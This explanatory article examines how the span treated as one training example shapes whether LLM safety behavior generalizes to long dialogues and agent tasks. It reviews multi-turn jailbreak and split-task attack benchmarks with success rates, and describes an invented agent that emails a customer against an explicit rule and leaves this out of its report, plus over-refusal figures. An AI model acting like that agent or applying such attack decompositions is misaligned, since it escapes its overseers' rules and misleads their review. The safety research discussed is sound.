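# How the unit of training data shapes which safety behaviors generalize

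## What counts as one training example

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. They then turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests, a stage called post-training. Safety training is part of this second stage and uses examples, so developers have to decide where each example begins and ends.

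That decision sets the unit of training data, which is the stretch of interaction that developers treat as one example when they train or score the model. The unit may be a single reply, a whole dialogue, or a trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's task with its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. (An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by searching files or sending email.) If a mistake depends on something outside the unit, nobody can label it, so training cannot penalize it. The choice of unit can also affect the model's generalization gap, which is how much less safely it behaves in conditions unlike those of its training.

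### How developers train a model after pretraining

A freshly pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example that such a model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer instead. People or a stronger model write good replies to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those replies token by token.

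A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as better, so it gives the model something to avoid as well as something to copy, while a demonstration gives it only something to copy. The mark is relative, so both outputs may be good or both poor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern that later recipes elaborated. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per prompt. They put helpfulness to the user first when they produced this data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

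Pairs like these train a reward model, a second network that gives any output a numerical score. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores fixes the odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. For a prompt $x$, a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$,

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferences that people actually expressed come out as probable as possible.

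In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that maps the history so far to a distribution over next replies or actions. The policy writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the policy can exploit quirks in the scores. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

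Refusal training uses the same methods on dangerous requests, with a refusal as the demonstration or as the preferred response in a pair. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive refusals, describes refusal as the most common approach to safety and cites criticism that the result can be shallow and brittle. A familiar side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines a request it should have helped with. OpenAI has moved to a different scheme, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards any safe help in the reply. GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than the older o3 on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. The scheme changes the grading criteria, which are chosen separately from the length of the stretch being graded.

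None of these methods requires examples to be a particular length. The "output" in a preference pair could be one sentence or a month of correspondence. Early practice nevertheless settled on the single reply, and the field's vocabulary still reflects that.

### Five boundaries

A turn is one message from the user or the environment together with the model's reply. Each example in single-turn data has one turn, while multi-turn examples have several, with later turns depending on earlier ones. "Multi-turn training" can mean different things because a training example has five boundaries, which can fall in different places.

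The history that the model receives as input may not include everything that happened. Context windows are finite, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, notes that long exchanges may require truncation, summaries or retrieval from an external memory. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, lets memory be handled differently for different tasks, so a trajectory is no longer one steadily growing text. A rule from the first message can therefore disappear from the model's input well before the task is over.

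Training adjusts the model on only some of the tokens in that input. Developers mask user messages and tool outputs, leaving them out of the error calculation, because the model doesn't need to learn to predict them. They can choose whether to mask the model's own earlier replies as well. Lambert describes one convention that trains on every reply in a conversation and another that trains only on the final reply. Under the second convention, developers can still train on every reply by "unrolling" a dialogue of $N$ turns into $N$ examples, each with one reply to learn and everything before it as context.

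How much text a person or reward model judges at once is a separate choice. According to Lambert, annotators normally compare replies only to the last prompt of a conversation, though some projects collect a preference at every turn and continue from the chosen reply. Process reward models score each step in a chain of reasoning. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons between two complete conversations.

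The horizon is the number of steps over which the policy earns reward for an action's consequences, and it can be far shorter than the task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, uses myopic optimization, which lets an agent work through several steps but rewards each action only for its immediate score. That score can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, but it doesn't depend on what actually happens later.

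The last boundary is the reset, where a new example starts. Reinforcement learning calls the stretch before the reset an episode, and the standard assumption is that rewards add up within an episode but never across episodes. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might feign good behavior during training, warns that a reset in the environment doesn't prove that the incentive stops there. It separates the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit such as a game of chess or a chat with one user, from the "incentivized episode", the span whose consequences training actually pushes the model to care about. In one example, an agent can each day either collect one point or give ten points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, one would expect the agent to learn to collect the point, and basic policy-gradient algorithms do learn this. But in experiments by Krueger and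 colleagues that *Scheming AIs* recounts, another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes settled on giving the points away almost 90 percent of the time, even though it was designed to ignore reward from future episodes.

Suppose a developer supplies a ten-turn dialogue, masks everything except the tenth reply, and has a grader score only that reply. The data are multi-turn, but the developer is training a single decision. An unsafe remark in the fourth reply goes unpenalized even though it is visible, and the model being trained may not have written it. The table compares this case with two others.

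| Boundary | Ten-turn dialogue, last reply scored | Ten-turn dialogue, one score for the whole | Agent task, each action scored alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| History the model receives | Nine turns and the tenth message | The dialogue so far, at each turn | The record so far, perhaps in summary |
| Tokens it trains on | The tenth reply | All ten replies | The agent's own text and tool calls |
| What the judge sees | The tenth reply, usually with its history | The finished dialogue | One action and its history, without the outcome |
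| Horizon | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Reset | After the tenth reply | After the tenth reply | At the end of the task |

### One decision or many

The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes the contrast exact. The state $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$; in a chat, it is the dialogue so far. The action $a_h$ is the model's next reply or tool call. Each action earns a reward $r(s_h,a_h)$, which may be zero, and the return is the sum of these rewards:

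$$G = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,h-1}\, r(s_h,a_h).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma=1$ every step counts in full.

Setting $H=1$ removes most of this. The policy receives a context $c$ and produces one reply $y$, which gets a score $r(c,y)$, and training maximizes the expected score. This is a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. The InstructGPT paper describes a "bandit environment" that presents a customer's prompt, scores the response and ends the episode. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reply doesn't affect what comes next, because the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote.

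With $H$ greater than 1 the model faces a Markov decision process, in which each action helps to determine the next state:

$$s_{h+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_h, a_h).$$

Lang and colleagues describe the next state in a conversation as the old dialogue plus the model's reply and the user's response. Training aims to maximize the expected return over the whole sequence. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) add two refinements for agents in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The agent receives only an observation of the state, such as the messages it has opened rather than the whole mail server. Its actions include both plain text and operations that query or alter the world outside the conversation.

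An invented example shows how the horizon $H$ changes which response training favors. A user asks a vague question. An immediate answer scores 0.6, while a clarifying question scores 0.4 because it doesn't yet give the user anything. The second turn scores 0.5 after the immediate answer and 0.9 after the clarifying question. With $H=1$, training favors the immediate answer, 0.6 to 0.4. With $H=2$ and no discount, it favors the clarifying question, 1.3 to 1.1. Setting $\gamma=0$ favors the immediate answer again, even though the conversation continues, because only the first turn's score counts. The same arithmetic can also favor bad conduct, when an innocent-looking first step allows a harmful second step to score well.

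A longer horizon also creates a credit assignment problem, because it is harder to tell which steps of a long interaction led to its final score. REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of this family, makes a sampled reply more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. When the model gives only a single reply, the reward clearly applies to that reply. But agent training often gives just one reward, at the end of the task. The simplest form of REINFORCE then makes all forty steps of a forty-step task more likely, or all of them less likely, regardless of which steps were good.

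The meaning of "step" depends on what counts as an action. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes token-level reinforcement learning, where each token is an action, from sequence-level reinforcement learning, where each complete reply is one action. A 300-token reply is therefore 300 steps at the token level and one step at the sequence level. The sequence-level count is more informative about safety across an interaction because it tracks how often the user or the environment gets to respond.

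A long transcript also does not amount to a long horizon. Li and colleagues separate static settings, where the history is given in advance, from interactive ones, where the next input depends on the model's reply. Fine-tuning on logged dialogues is static because the later turns stay the same even if the model would have answered differently at turn three. On-policy data, which the model produces itself during training, avoid this mismatch because the model meets the situations it creates. In theory, when a learner copies a teacher with a small error rate $\epsilon$, the loss over $L$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$, since each mistake leads to a less familiar state where another is more likely. Practice on the learner's own states, with corrections from the teacher, can reduce the growth to $\epsilon L$. Lambert offers this result as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee,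 which seems right because the proof assumes simple right-or-wrong actions.

### An email at step 40

In an invented example, a manager asks an office agent to clear a backlog of overdue invoices and tells it in her opening message never to email customers without her approval. The agent opens ledgers, matches payments, and asks the manager two questions about account codes, which she answers. At step 39 it finds that the company has billed one customer twice. At step 40, without anyone's approval, it emails that customer a courteous and accurate apology with a refund date. At step 45 it reports that the backlog is clear.

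Splitting the record into single replies makes step 40 its own example, consisting of a ledger entry that shows a double charge and a polite email that corrects it. A labeler who saw only that example would probably mark it as good, and training would reinforce the breach. If the preceding 39 steps are attached as context, the labeler still scores a single reply but can also see the rule it breaks. The problem with single replies therefore comes more from the missing context than from scoring one action at a time.

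The dialogue between the manager and the agent consists of the opening instruction, the two questions with their answers, and the closing report. A labeler who reads it will see the rule but no sign that the agent broke it, because the agent sent the email through a tool and did not mention it in the closing report. If the report had mentioned informing the customer, a careful labeler might have become suspicious, but the label would then depend on the agent's own account of its conduct.

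The trajectory contains the rule, the email and everything between them. Sending the email was an offense partly because no approval came, and a labeler can confirm that only by checking the places where approval could have appeared. If the manager had written "go ahead and contact them" at step 22, the same email would have been proper under the same rule.

Once the labeler has spotted the mistake, the penalty still has to be applied to the right step. Marking step 40 penalizes only the mistake, while one low score for the whole trajectory also penalizes 44 steps of careful bookkeeping. The effect of the penalty also depends on what the model's input contained at step 40. If an automatic summary had dropped the manager's rule by step 30, the model could not tell this case from one in which emailing customers is fine. The penalty would then probably discourage such emails in general, which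 is another route to over-refusal. A separate question is whether people or models can reliably judge records this long.

Researchers and developers hold four positions on how to choose the unit of training. The one that needs the fewest resources is to train on single replies, expecting that good conduct learned in short exchanges will carry over to long ones. Others want training to cover the whole interaction, meaning dialogues for chatbots and trajectories for agents, because mistakes like the one at step 40 show up only there. A third group thinks the content and variety of the examples, rather than their length, decide what generalizes. Farquhar and colleagues, who are concerned with far more capable future systems, would let an agent work over many steps but keep the rewarded horizon short, so that training gives it no incentive to learn multi-step strategies that its overseers do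 not understand. Developers can combine these positions. For example, a developer could teach refusals on single requests, vary the subject matter widely, and then show a judge the office agent's full history while rewarding each action on its own.

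## How safety differs between single messages, long dialogues and agent tasks

All four positions have to fit the same measurements, which compare how safely models behave over short and long interactions. The best-known statement on the subject, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), contains no figures. It followed cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, and it says that OpenAI's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

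In Anthropic's published tests, its Claude models responded appropriately to users who raised suicide or self-harm less often in multi-turn conversations than in single messages. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 97.2 percent of the time on single messages that carried clear risk, but 56 percent of the time in multi-turn conversations. The gap was smaller for the newer Sonnet 4.5 (98.7 and 78 percent) and Opus 4.5 (98.6 and 86 percent). Anthropic thinks the newer models do better in conversation partly because they can acknowledge a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

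A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single message does. That alone can produce a large gap in safety between the two, even if the effect of safety training doesn't wear off as the conversation goes on.

### What repeated exposure predicts

Suppose a model fails on each turn with probability $p$, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ turns is

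$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a failure rate of 2 percent per turn, the formula gives a 33 percent chance of at least one failure in a 20-turn conversation, even though the model is as safe on turn 20 as on turn 1. If 60 percent of 20-turn conversations contained a failure, solving for $p$ would give an average failure rate of about 4.5 percent per turn. That is more than twice the rate on a single message, so the failure rate would have risen during the conversation.

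The same calculation makes Anthropic's figures harder to interpret. Opus 4.1 failed on 2.8 percent of single messages, which predicts failures in 43 percent of 20-turn conversations, close to the observed 44 percent. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation predicts 23 percent, and the observed figure is 22. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 25 percent, but the observed figure is only 14. If the test conversations ran to about 20 turns, repeated exposure could account for the whole drop. If they ran to five turns, it would predict failures in only 13 percent of Opus 4.1's conversations, and most of that model's drop would need another explanation. The comparison also depends on whether a typical turn in those conversations was as difficult as the single messages.

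The formula unrealistically treats all conversations as equally risky. A model might fail on 20 percent of turns in one conversation in ten and never fail in the other nine. Its failure rate on first turns is again 2 percent, but after 20 turns just under 10 percent of its conversations have failed, because the failures are concentrated in the same few. Variation of this kind can only lower the total, so the formula gives an upper limit on what constant rates can produce. A total above that limit means that failure rates changed during the conversations. A total below it can result from variation between conversations alone, so it doesn't show that the model became safer.

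Even when something did change during an interaction, it may not have been the model. Users may ask for worse things later in a conversation, or the opportunity for harm may arise only late. The office agent in the earlier example could not have written to the double-billed customer before step 39, when it found the error. A clean test would give the same model the same request early and late in an interaction, but most published comparisons are less controlled.

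### Long conversations

OpenAI published its first figure for long conversations two months after its August statement, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company built a test set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing ones on which models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable on this set, and said that the October version of GPT-5 stayed safe more reliably over long conversations about self-harm.

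That percentage could describe either replies or conversations. If 95 percent of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, 64 percent of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one bad reply. If 95 percent of 20-turn conversations contained no bad reply, the same assumption would put the failure rate per reply at about a quarter of a percent.

A system card reports a developer's safety tests of a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 by type of harm. The share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5 to 89.0 percent on requests for self-harm instructions, and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent where users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI chose the test cases because earlier models handled them badly, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The addendum doesn't break down the results by conversation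 length, so they can't show whether replies improved early or late in conversations.

OpenAI returned to the problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). After further training, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the remaining failure rates are unknown. A 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, which leaves 10 percent unsafe.

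In the same work, OpenAI treats even a whole dialogue as too small a unit for some risks. A user may show signs of harmful intent in one chat and make an innocent-looking request in the next. OpenAI therefore had a model write short notes on safety-relevant context, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases.

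Developers' system cards from 2026 mostly divide results by type of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), multi-turn jailbreaks, harmful requests to agents, and mental-health dialogues with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also separates multi-turn jailbreaks and simulated dialogues from its tests with challenging prompts. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-severity cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests, while its multi-turn behavior was in line with Opus 4.8. On a new multi-turn test about election integrity, Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline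 responses than its predecessor. These results are useful for comparing one model with the next but less useful for measuring the effect of length, because separate tests usually differ in content as well.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to study that effect more directly in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They treat the dialogue so far as a visible stand-in for an internal state, which can move from refusing to complying. Their framework, STAR, runs dialogues of up to seven turns around a request the model should refuse. GPT-4o grades each reply from 1 to 5, and the dialogue counts as a failure if any reply scores 5.

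On 50 requests from an established benchmark, the share of dialogues that failed was 94.5 percent for GPT-4o, 74.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.0 percent for the smaller version of Llama 3 and 85.5 percent for the larger. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates can't be used to judge current systems.

The apparent gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks depends on which single-turn attack is used for comparison. In one comparison on GPT-4o, three single-turn methods succeeded 12.5, 39.0 and 70.5 percent of the time, while multi-turn methods ranged from 17.5 to 94.5 percent. The weakest multi-turn method did worse than two of the three single-turn methods, so the quality of the attack evidently matters a great deal, whatever the number of turns.

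Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of STAR to see what each contributed, using the smaller Llama 3 model and a second benchmark. The full procedure had produced failures on 94.0 percent of requests there. Removing the dialogue history, which left a series of separate single-turn queries, lowered the failure rate by 25.5 points, more than any other removal. They take this as proof that failure depends on accumulated history. But the failure rate was still roughly 68 percent, so repeated attempts with no shared history were enough to produce most of the failures.

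A different experiment, which held the final request fixed and changed only what came before it, gives better evidence that history matters. Shuffling the earlier parts of the dialogue or cutting some of them made the model less likely to comply. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, most strongly when the refusal came late or replaced the opening. Repeated exposure cannot explain these differences, since the model was answering the same last request each time. More history did not always make the model less safe, since keeping the last two parts of a dialogue led to less compliance than keeping only the last one.

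Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that earlier work had found to accompany refusals. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the strength of this signal was 2.35 for a plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of a STAR dialogue, 0.08 after the second and slightly below zero by the third. Nearly all of the fall came on the first turn. The researchers conclude that a decisive opening can be enough, without gradually wearing the model down.

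### Agent tasks

Agents can behave less safely than chatbots even when a user gives them just one instruction. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., ICLR 2025) reported this early on, using BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Models that refused such requests in a chat often attempted them when controlling the browser. This gap is between the chat and browser settings, and it would exist even if the number of user messages made no difference.

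Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, added the number of messages to the comparison. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 harmful tasks for agents that work with files, web browsers, databases, the note-taking service Notion or the command line. Each task has two versions with the same harmful outcome, one given in a single message and the other spread over two to seven messages (3.2 on average). GPT-4.1 reads the record of each run and classifies the task as completed, refused or failed for another reason. The attack success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completed.

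All six models completed more of the multi-turn tasks than the single-message ones, by an average of 16 percentage points (printed as "16%" in the paper). Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 44.7 percent to about 72 percent, which is 27 points, or roughly 60 percent in relative terms. GPT-5.2 rose by 14 points to 51 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest rise, 9 points, but it started from about 80 percent and had little room to get worse. A model can therefore have a small gap and still be very unsafe on both kinds of task.

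Repeated exposure works in the opposite direction here. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes the task, and a refusal at any turn counts as a refusal of the whole task, so each extra turn gives the model another chance to stop. Claude refused 43.6 percent of the single-message tasks. If it had refused at that rate on each of three turns, independently, it would have reached the end without refusing only 18 percent of the time. It completed 72 percent of the multi-turn tasks, so it must have been much less likely to refuse any given message. That could be because each message reveals less of the harmful purpose than the original request did.

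The size of the gap also varies with the tasks and with which people or models divide them up. On a 100-task subset, over three runs, Claude's rate rose from 43.3 to 88.0 percent. When four human experts divided another 100 tasks, the rate rose from 39 to 93 percent. The 16-point average comes from one benchmark's tasks and models, and other mixtures could give very different numbers.

Li, Yu and colleagues then varied the number of turns for Claude on 70 tasks. In one version, they spread each task over more messages, which raised the success rate from 14.3 percent to 58.6 percent at ten turns. In the other, they placed unrelated simple tasks between the original messages. This second version comes closest of the paper's comparisons to isolating length, because the padding made the interaction longer without making it more harmful. The success rate still rose, but it stayed below the rate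 for tasks spread over more messages.

Agents that fail still seem able to recognize harm. In a defense called ToolShield, the agent tries out a new tool in a safe environment, writes notes on what could go wrong, and keeps those notes in its context when it works for real users. Without retraining, this cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Claude from 72 to 22 percent. With the notes in its context, the agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks.

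The same way of splitting a harmful request can make one model less safe and leave another unaffected, and adding sub-agents does not reliably increase the risk. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* examines harmful queries split across several files, which either one agent or a group of sub-agents then reads. The study covers five models and 11 conditions. DeepSeek V3.2 reached a mean score of 0.591 in one of the conditions with sub-agents. Gemma 4 31B became more compliant when a single agent read the files, but its scores were near zero whenever sub-agents did. Qwen3.6-Plus remained robust throughout.

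*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. When agents built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus refused, they almost always did so at the first step. MirrorGuard, a separate safeguard that reassesses the risk at every step from the screen and the model's reasoning, produced many refusals at steps two and three. The study also found that a model which always refused when it worked alone almost never refused inside a multi-agent system, where it received the job as a series of subtasks. One would expect this pattern if refusal training had taught the models to judge an opening request but had given them much less practice at stopping work already under way. The study did not test that explanation by changing the training.

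### Failure rates at successive turns

Most of these studies report one overall result for each interaction. STAR's main results count whether a dialogue ever reached the worst grade, MT-AgentRisk counts whether the agent completed the task, and the split-request study gives scores for whole conditions. Anthropic's percentages for suicide and self-harm apply to whole scenarios. MT-AgentRisk compares tasks with different numbers of turns for Claude, but a rate for ten-turn tasks doesn't show which turn went wrong. Fewer studies report turn-by-turn data. STAR reports them for the refusal signal inside one model, and *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports them for refusals in the first five steps.

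The broadest data on failure at different lengths come from a similarly named benchmark, *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026). *BLINDSPOT* tested 13 models as tool-using agents in 35 scenarios, with 22 families of attack and an average of 14.7 turns. A simulated user, honest or hostile, writes each message in response to what the agent has just done. Whether the outcome counts as safe depends on the scenario's rules, the permissions in force and the actions the agent carried out. Model judges and human reviewers decide unclear cases. Eight metrics cover unsafe completions, correct refusals, completion of legitimate tasks, over-refusal, technical breakdowns, a combined calibration score, failure over repeated runs, and failure after an initial refusal.

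Asif and colleagues ran the same configurations with limits of one, four and eight turns and at full length. The table gives the percentage of unsafe completions for six of the models. The last column applies the formula for repeated exposure to the one-turn rate. It shows a range because the published rates are rounded to whole numbers, so a printed 5 could be anything from 4.5 to 5.5.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Predicted at 8 turns from a constant rate |
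|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0–4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4–11 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 31–36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 14 | 22 | 29 | 42–46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 62–66 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 79–81 |

Failures accumulate over turns in every row, so Asif and colleagues are right that short tests underestimate the total risk. But the totals never exceed what a constant failure rate per turn could produce, and for the four weaker models they fall far below it. GPT-4o failed in 5 percent of one-turn runs, and its later totals imply a rate of about 2.2 percent per turn from the second turn to the fourth and 1.7 percent from the fifth to the eighth. For the two stronger models, the figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether the rate rises, holds steady or falls.

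Differences between configurations may explain why GPT-4o's failures grow slowly across turns. Some configurations are more dangerous than others, and the ones that fail early leave an easier set behind. The slow growth therefore does not show that GPT-4o becomes safer as it works. Asif and colleagues' repeated runs can be used to test for these differences. Separate runs share no history, so if every configuration were equally risky, GPT-4o's 23 percent failure rate in one run would imply that 73 percent of configurations fail at least once in five runs. The actual figure was 42 percent, so the differences must be large.

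A limit on turns is also not quite the same as a position within a conversation, because a simulated user with only one turn may behave differently from one who is opening a longer exchange. Asif and colleagues label three of the 22 attack families as one-shot and 14 as staged, which means the dangerous request may come well after the start. Part of the growth with length therefore comes from attacks that a short run cuts off before they become dangerous.

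The benchmark also compares attackers who can read the agent's replies with attackers who cannot. Reading the replies raised the rate of unsafe completions for every model, from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Asif and colleagues infer that repeated sampling doesn't fully explain why long interactions are risky. The inference holds, but the two conditions differ in the user's behavior. An attacker who learns from each reply makes better attempts later, even if the model's own tendencies stay the same.

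An agent can behave well for many turns and then fail. In a set of 16 unsafe trajectories, none had failed by turn 4, three had failed by turn 5, half by turn 11, and the last at turn 19. These cases are too few to show how often this happens. The benchmark contains more than 500 unsafe trajectories, and the results for all configurations look different. GPT-4o's failure rate, for example, had already reached 11 percent by turn 4, half of its eventual 22 percent.

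Some agents also refused correctly at first but complied later in the same interaction, much like the chatbot in OpenAI's August example. This was rare among the strongest models and much more common among the weaker ones. A test that stops at the first refusal would count all those runs as safe.

BLINDSPOT measures how models handle legitimate tasks as well as how often they complete unsafe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 4 percent, but it completed only 72 percent of legitimate tasks and refused 17 percent of them without good reason. Llama 3.3 70B had a slightly higher unsafe rate, 7 percent, and completed 97 percent of legitimate tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had high rates of both unsafe completions (41 percent) and over-refusal (30 percent). Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a developer guide to one of the company's newest models, has an entry on "caution that builds up".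 The phrase suggests that a model can become too cautious during a long task, which would look like an improvement on any test that counts only unsafe actions.

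## The case for training on single replies

Defenders of single-reply training can argue that it may also improve safety in long conversations, even though models fail more often in those than in short ones. A language model uses the same parameters on every turn, and on the ninth turn it takes the previous eight as input. If training on isolated requests has made the model sensitive to harmful intent, it may also be sensitive to intent that emerges over nine messages.

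Training on single replies has considerable practical advantages. A labeler can judge one reply without reading forty routine steps, and nobody has to script or simulate the turns that follow. The reward arrives as soon as the reply ends, which avoids the problem of assigning credit across turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument about coverage. Training dialogues protect against the attack strategies they contain, but different attack histories often lead to similar harmful answers, so training directly against those answers might also work against attacks that no one has thought to include.

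### How the single reply became standard

Training on single replies suited OpenAI's product when it built InstructGPT, because most of the prompts came from customers using an early text interface and only about 8 percent of the uses were chat. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model scored each ranked reply separately. The trained models also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in the training data. This was early evidence that behavior learned from narrow examples can spread to new subjects and languages, but it didn't show whether the behavior spreads to later turns of a conversation.

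Anthropic's data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came from conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. They picked one and continued from it, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. They could see the whole conversation, but each judgment compared two candidate replies. The reward model gave its score at the end of a reply, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to write one reply to each prompt. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* also described this data as a prompt and a pair of responses.

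It is less clear whether raters agree more easily on single replies. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Neither team measured agreement on whole dialogues, so these figures can't show which unit is easier to agree on. Longer histories did not make raters' choices much harder to predict, however. Anthropic's reward model was only slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant across those.

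The Anthropic data did have a flaw after the first turn. Workers trying to provoke bad behavior chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The later turns therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues proposed asking workers to choose the best reply instead, which would fix the problem while keeping the single reply as the unit of training data.

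### What the preference loss leaves out

The earlier formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability, is the Bradley-Terry model. To fit it, training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by two points, it is 0.13.

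Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone changes both scores equally and leaves the loss as it was:

$$\big[r(x,y_c)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_r)+f(x)\big]=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

In a dialogue, $x$ includes everything the model has said so far. If its fourth reply was unsafe, both candidates for the tenth reply share that history, so the mistake cancels out of the loss. The loss also contains no later turns, so a reply that makes it easier for trouble to arise two messages later isn't penalized for it unless the rater foresaw the trouble. Two unsafe replies with scores of −5 and −7 also produce the same loss as two good ones with scores of 7 and 5, because the difference is 2 in both cases.

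Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, has a related weakness. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyzed DPO's gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network. They found that the push towards the safe reply weakens once that reply's probability has risen enough relative to the harmful one's, even if the model is still unlikely to produce the safe reply.

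Li and colleagues prove a more general limit. Two policies can have identical losses on the training pairs while one is safe throughout a dialogue of $T$ turns and the other is unsafe on every turn. The loss constrains behavior only in the situations that appear in the data, and deployment includes others. But the proof applies to training on any finite set of situations, including a finite set of dialogues. Developers have to rely on some generalization whatever the unit of training data, and the dispute is over how much they can expect from single replies.

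### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The main criticism of this kind of training is that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how safety-trained models and their pretrained originals predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed substantially at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model, began 96 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

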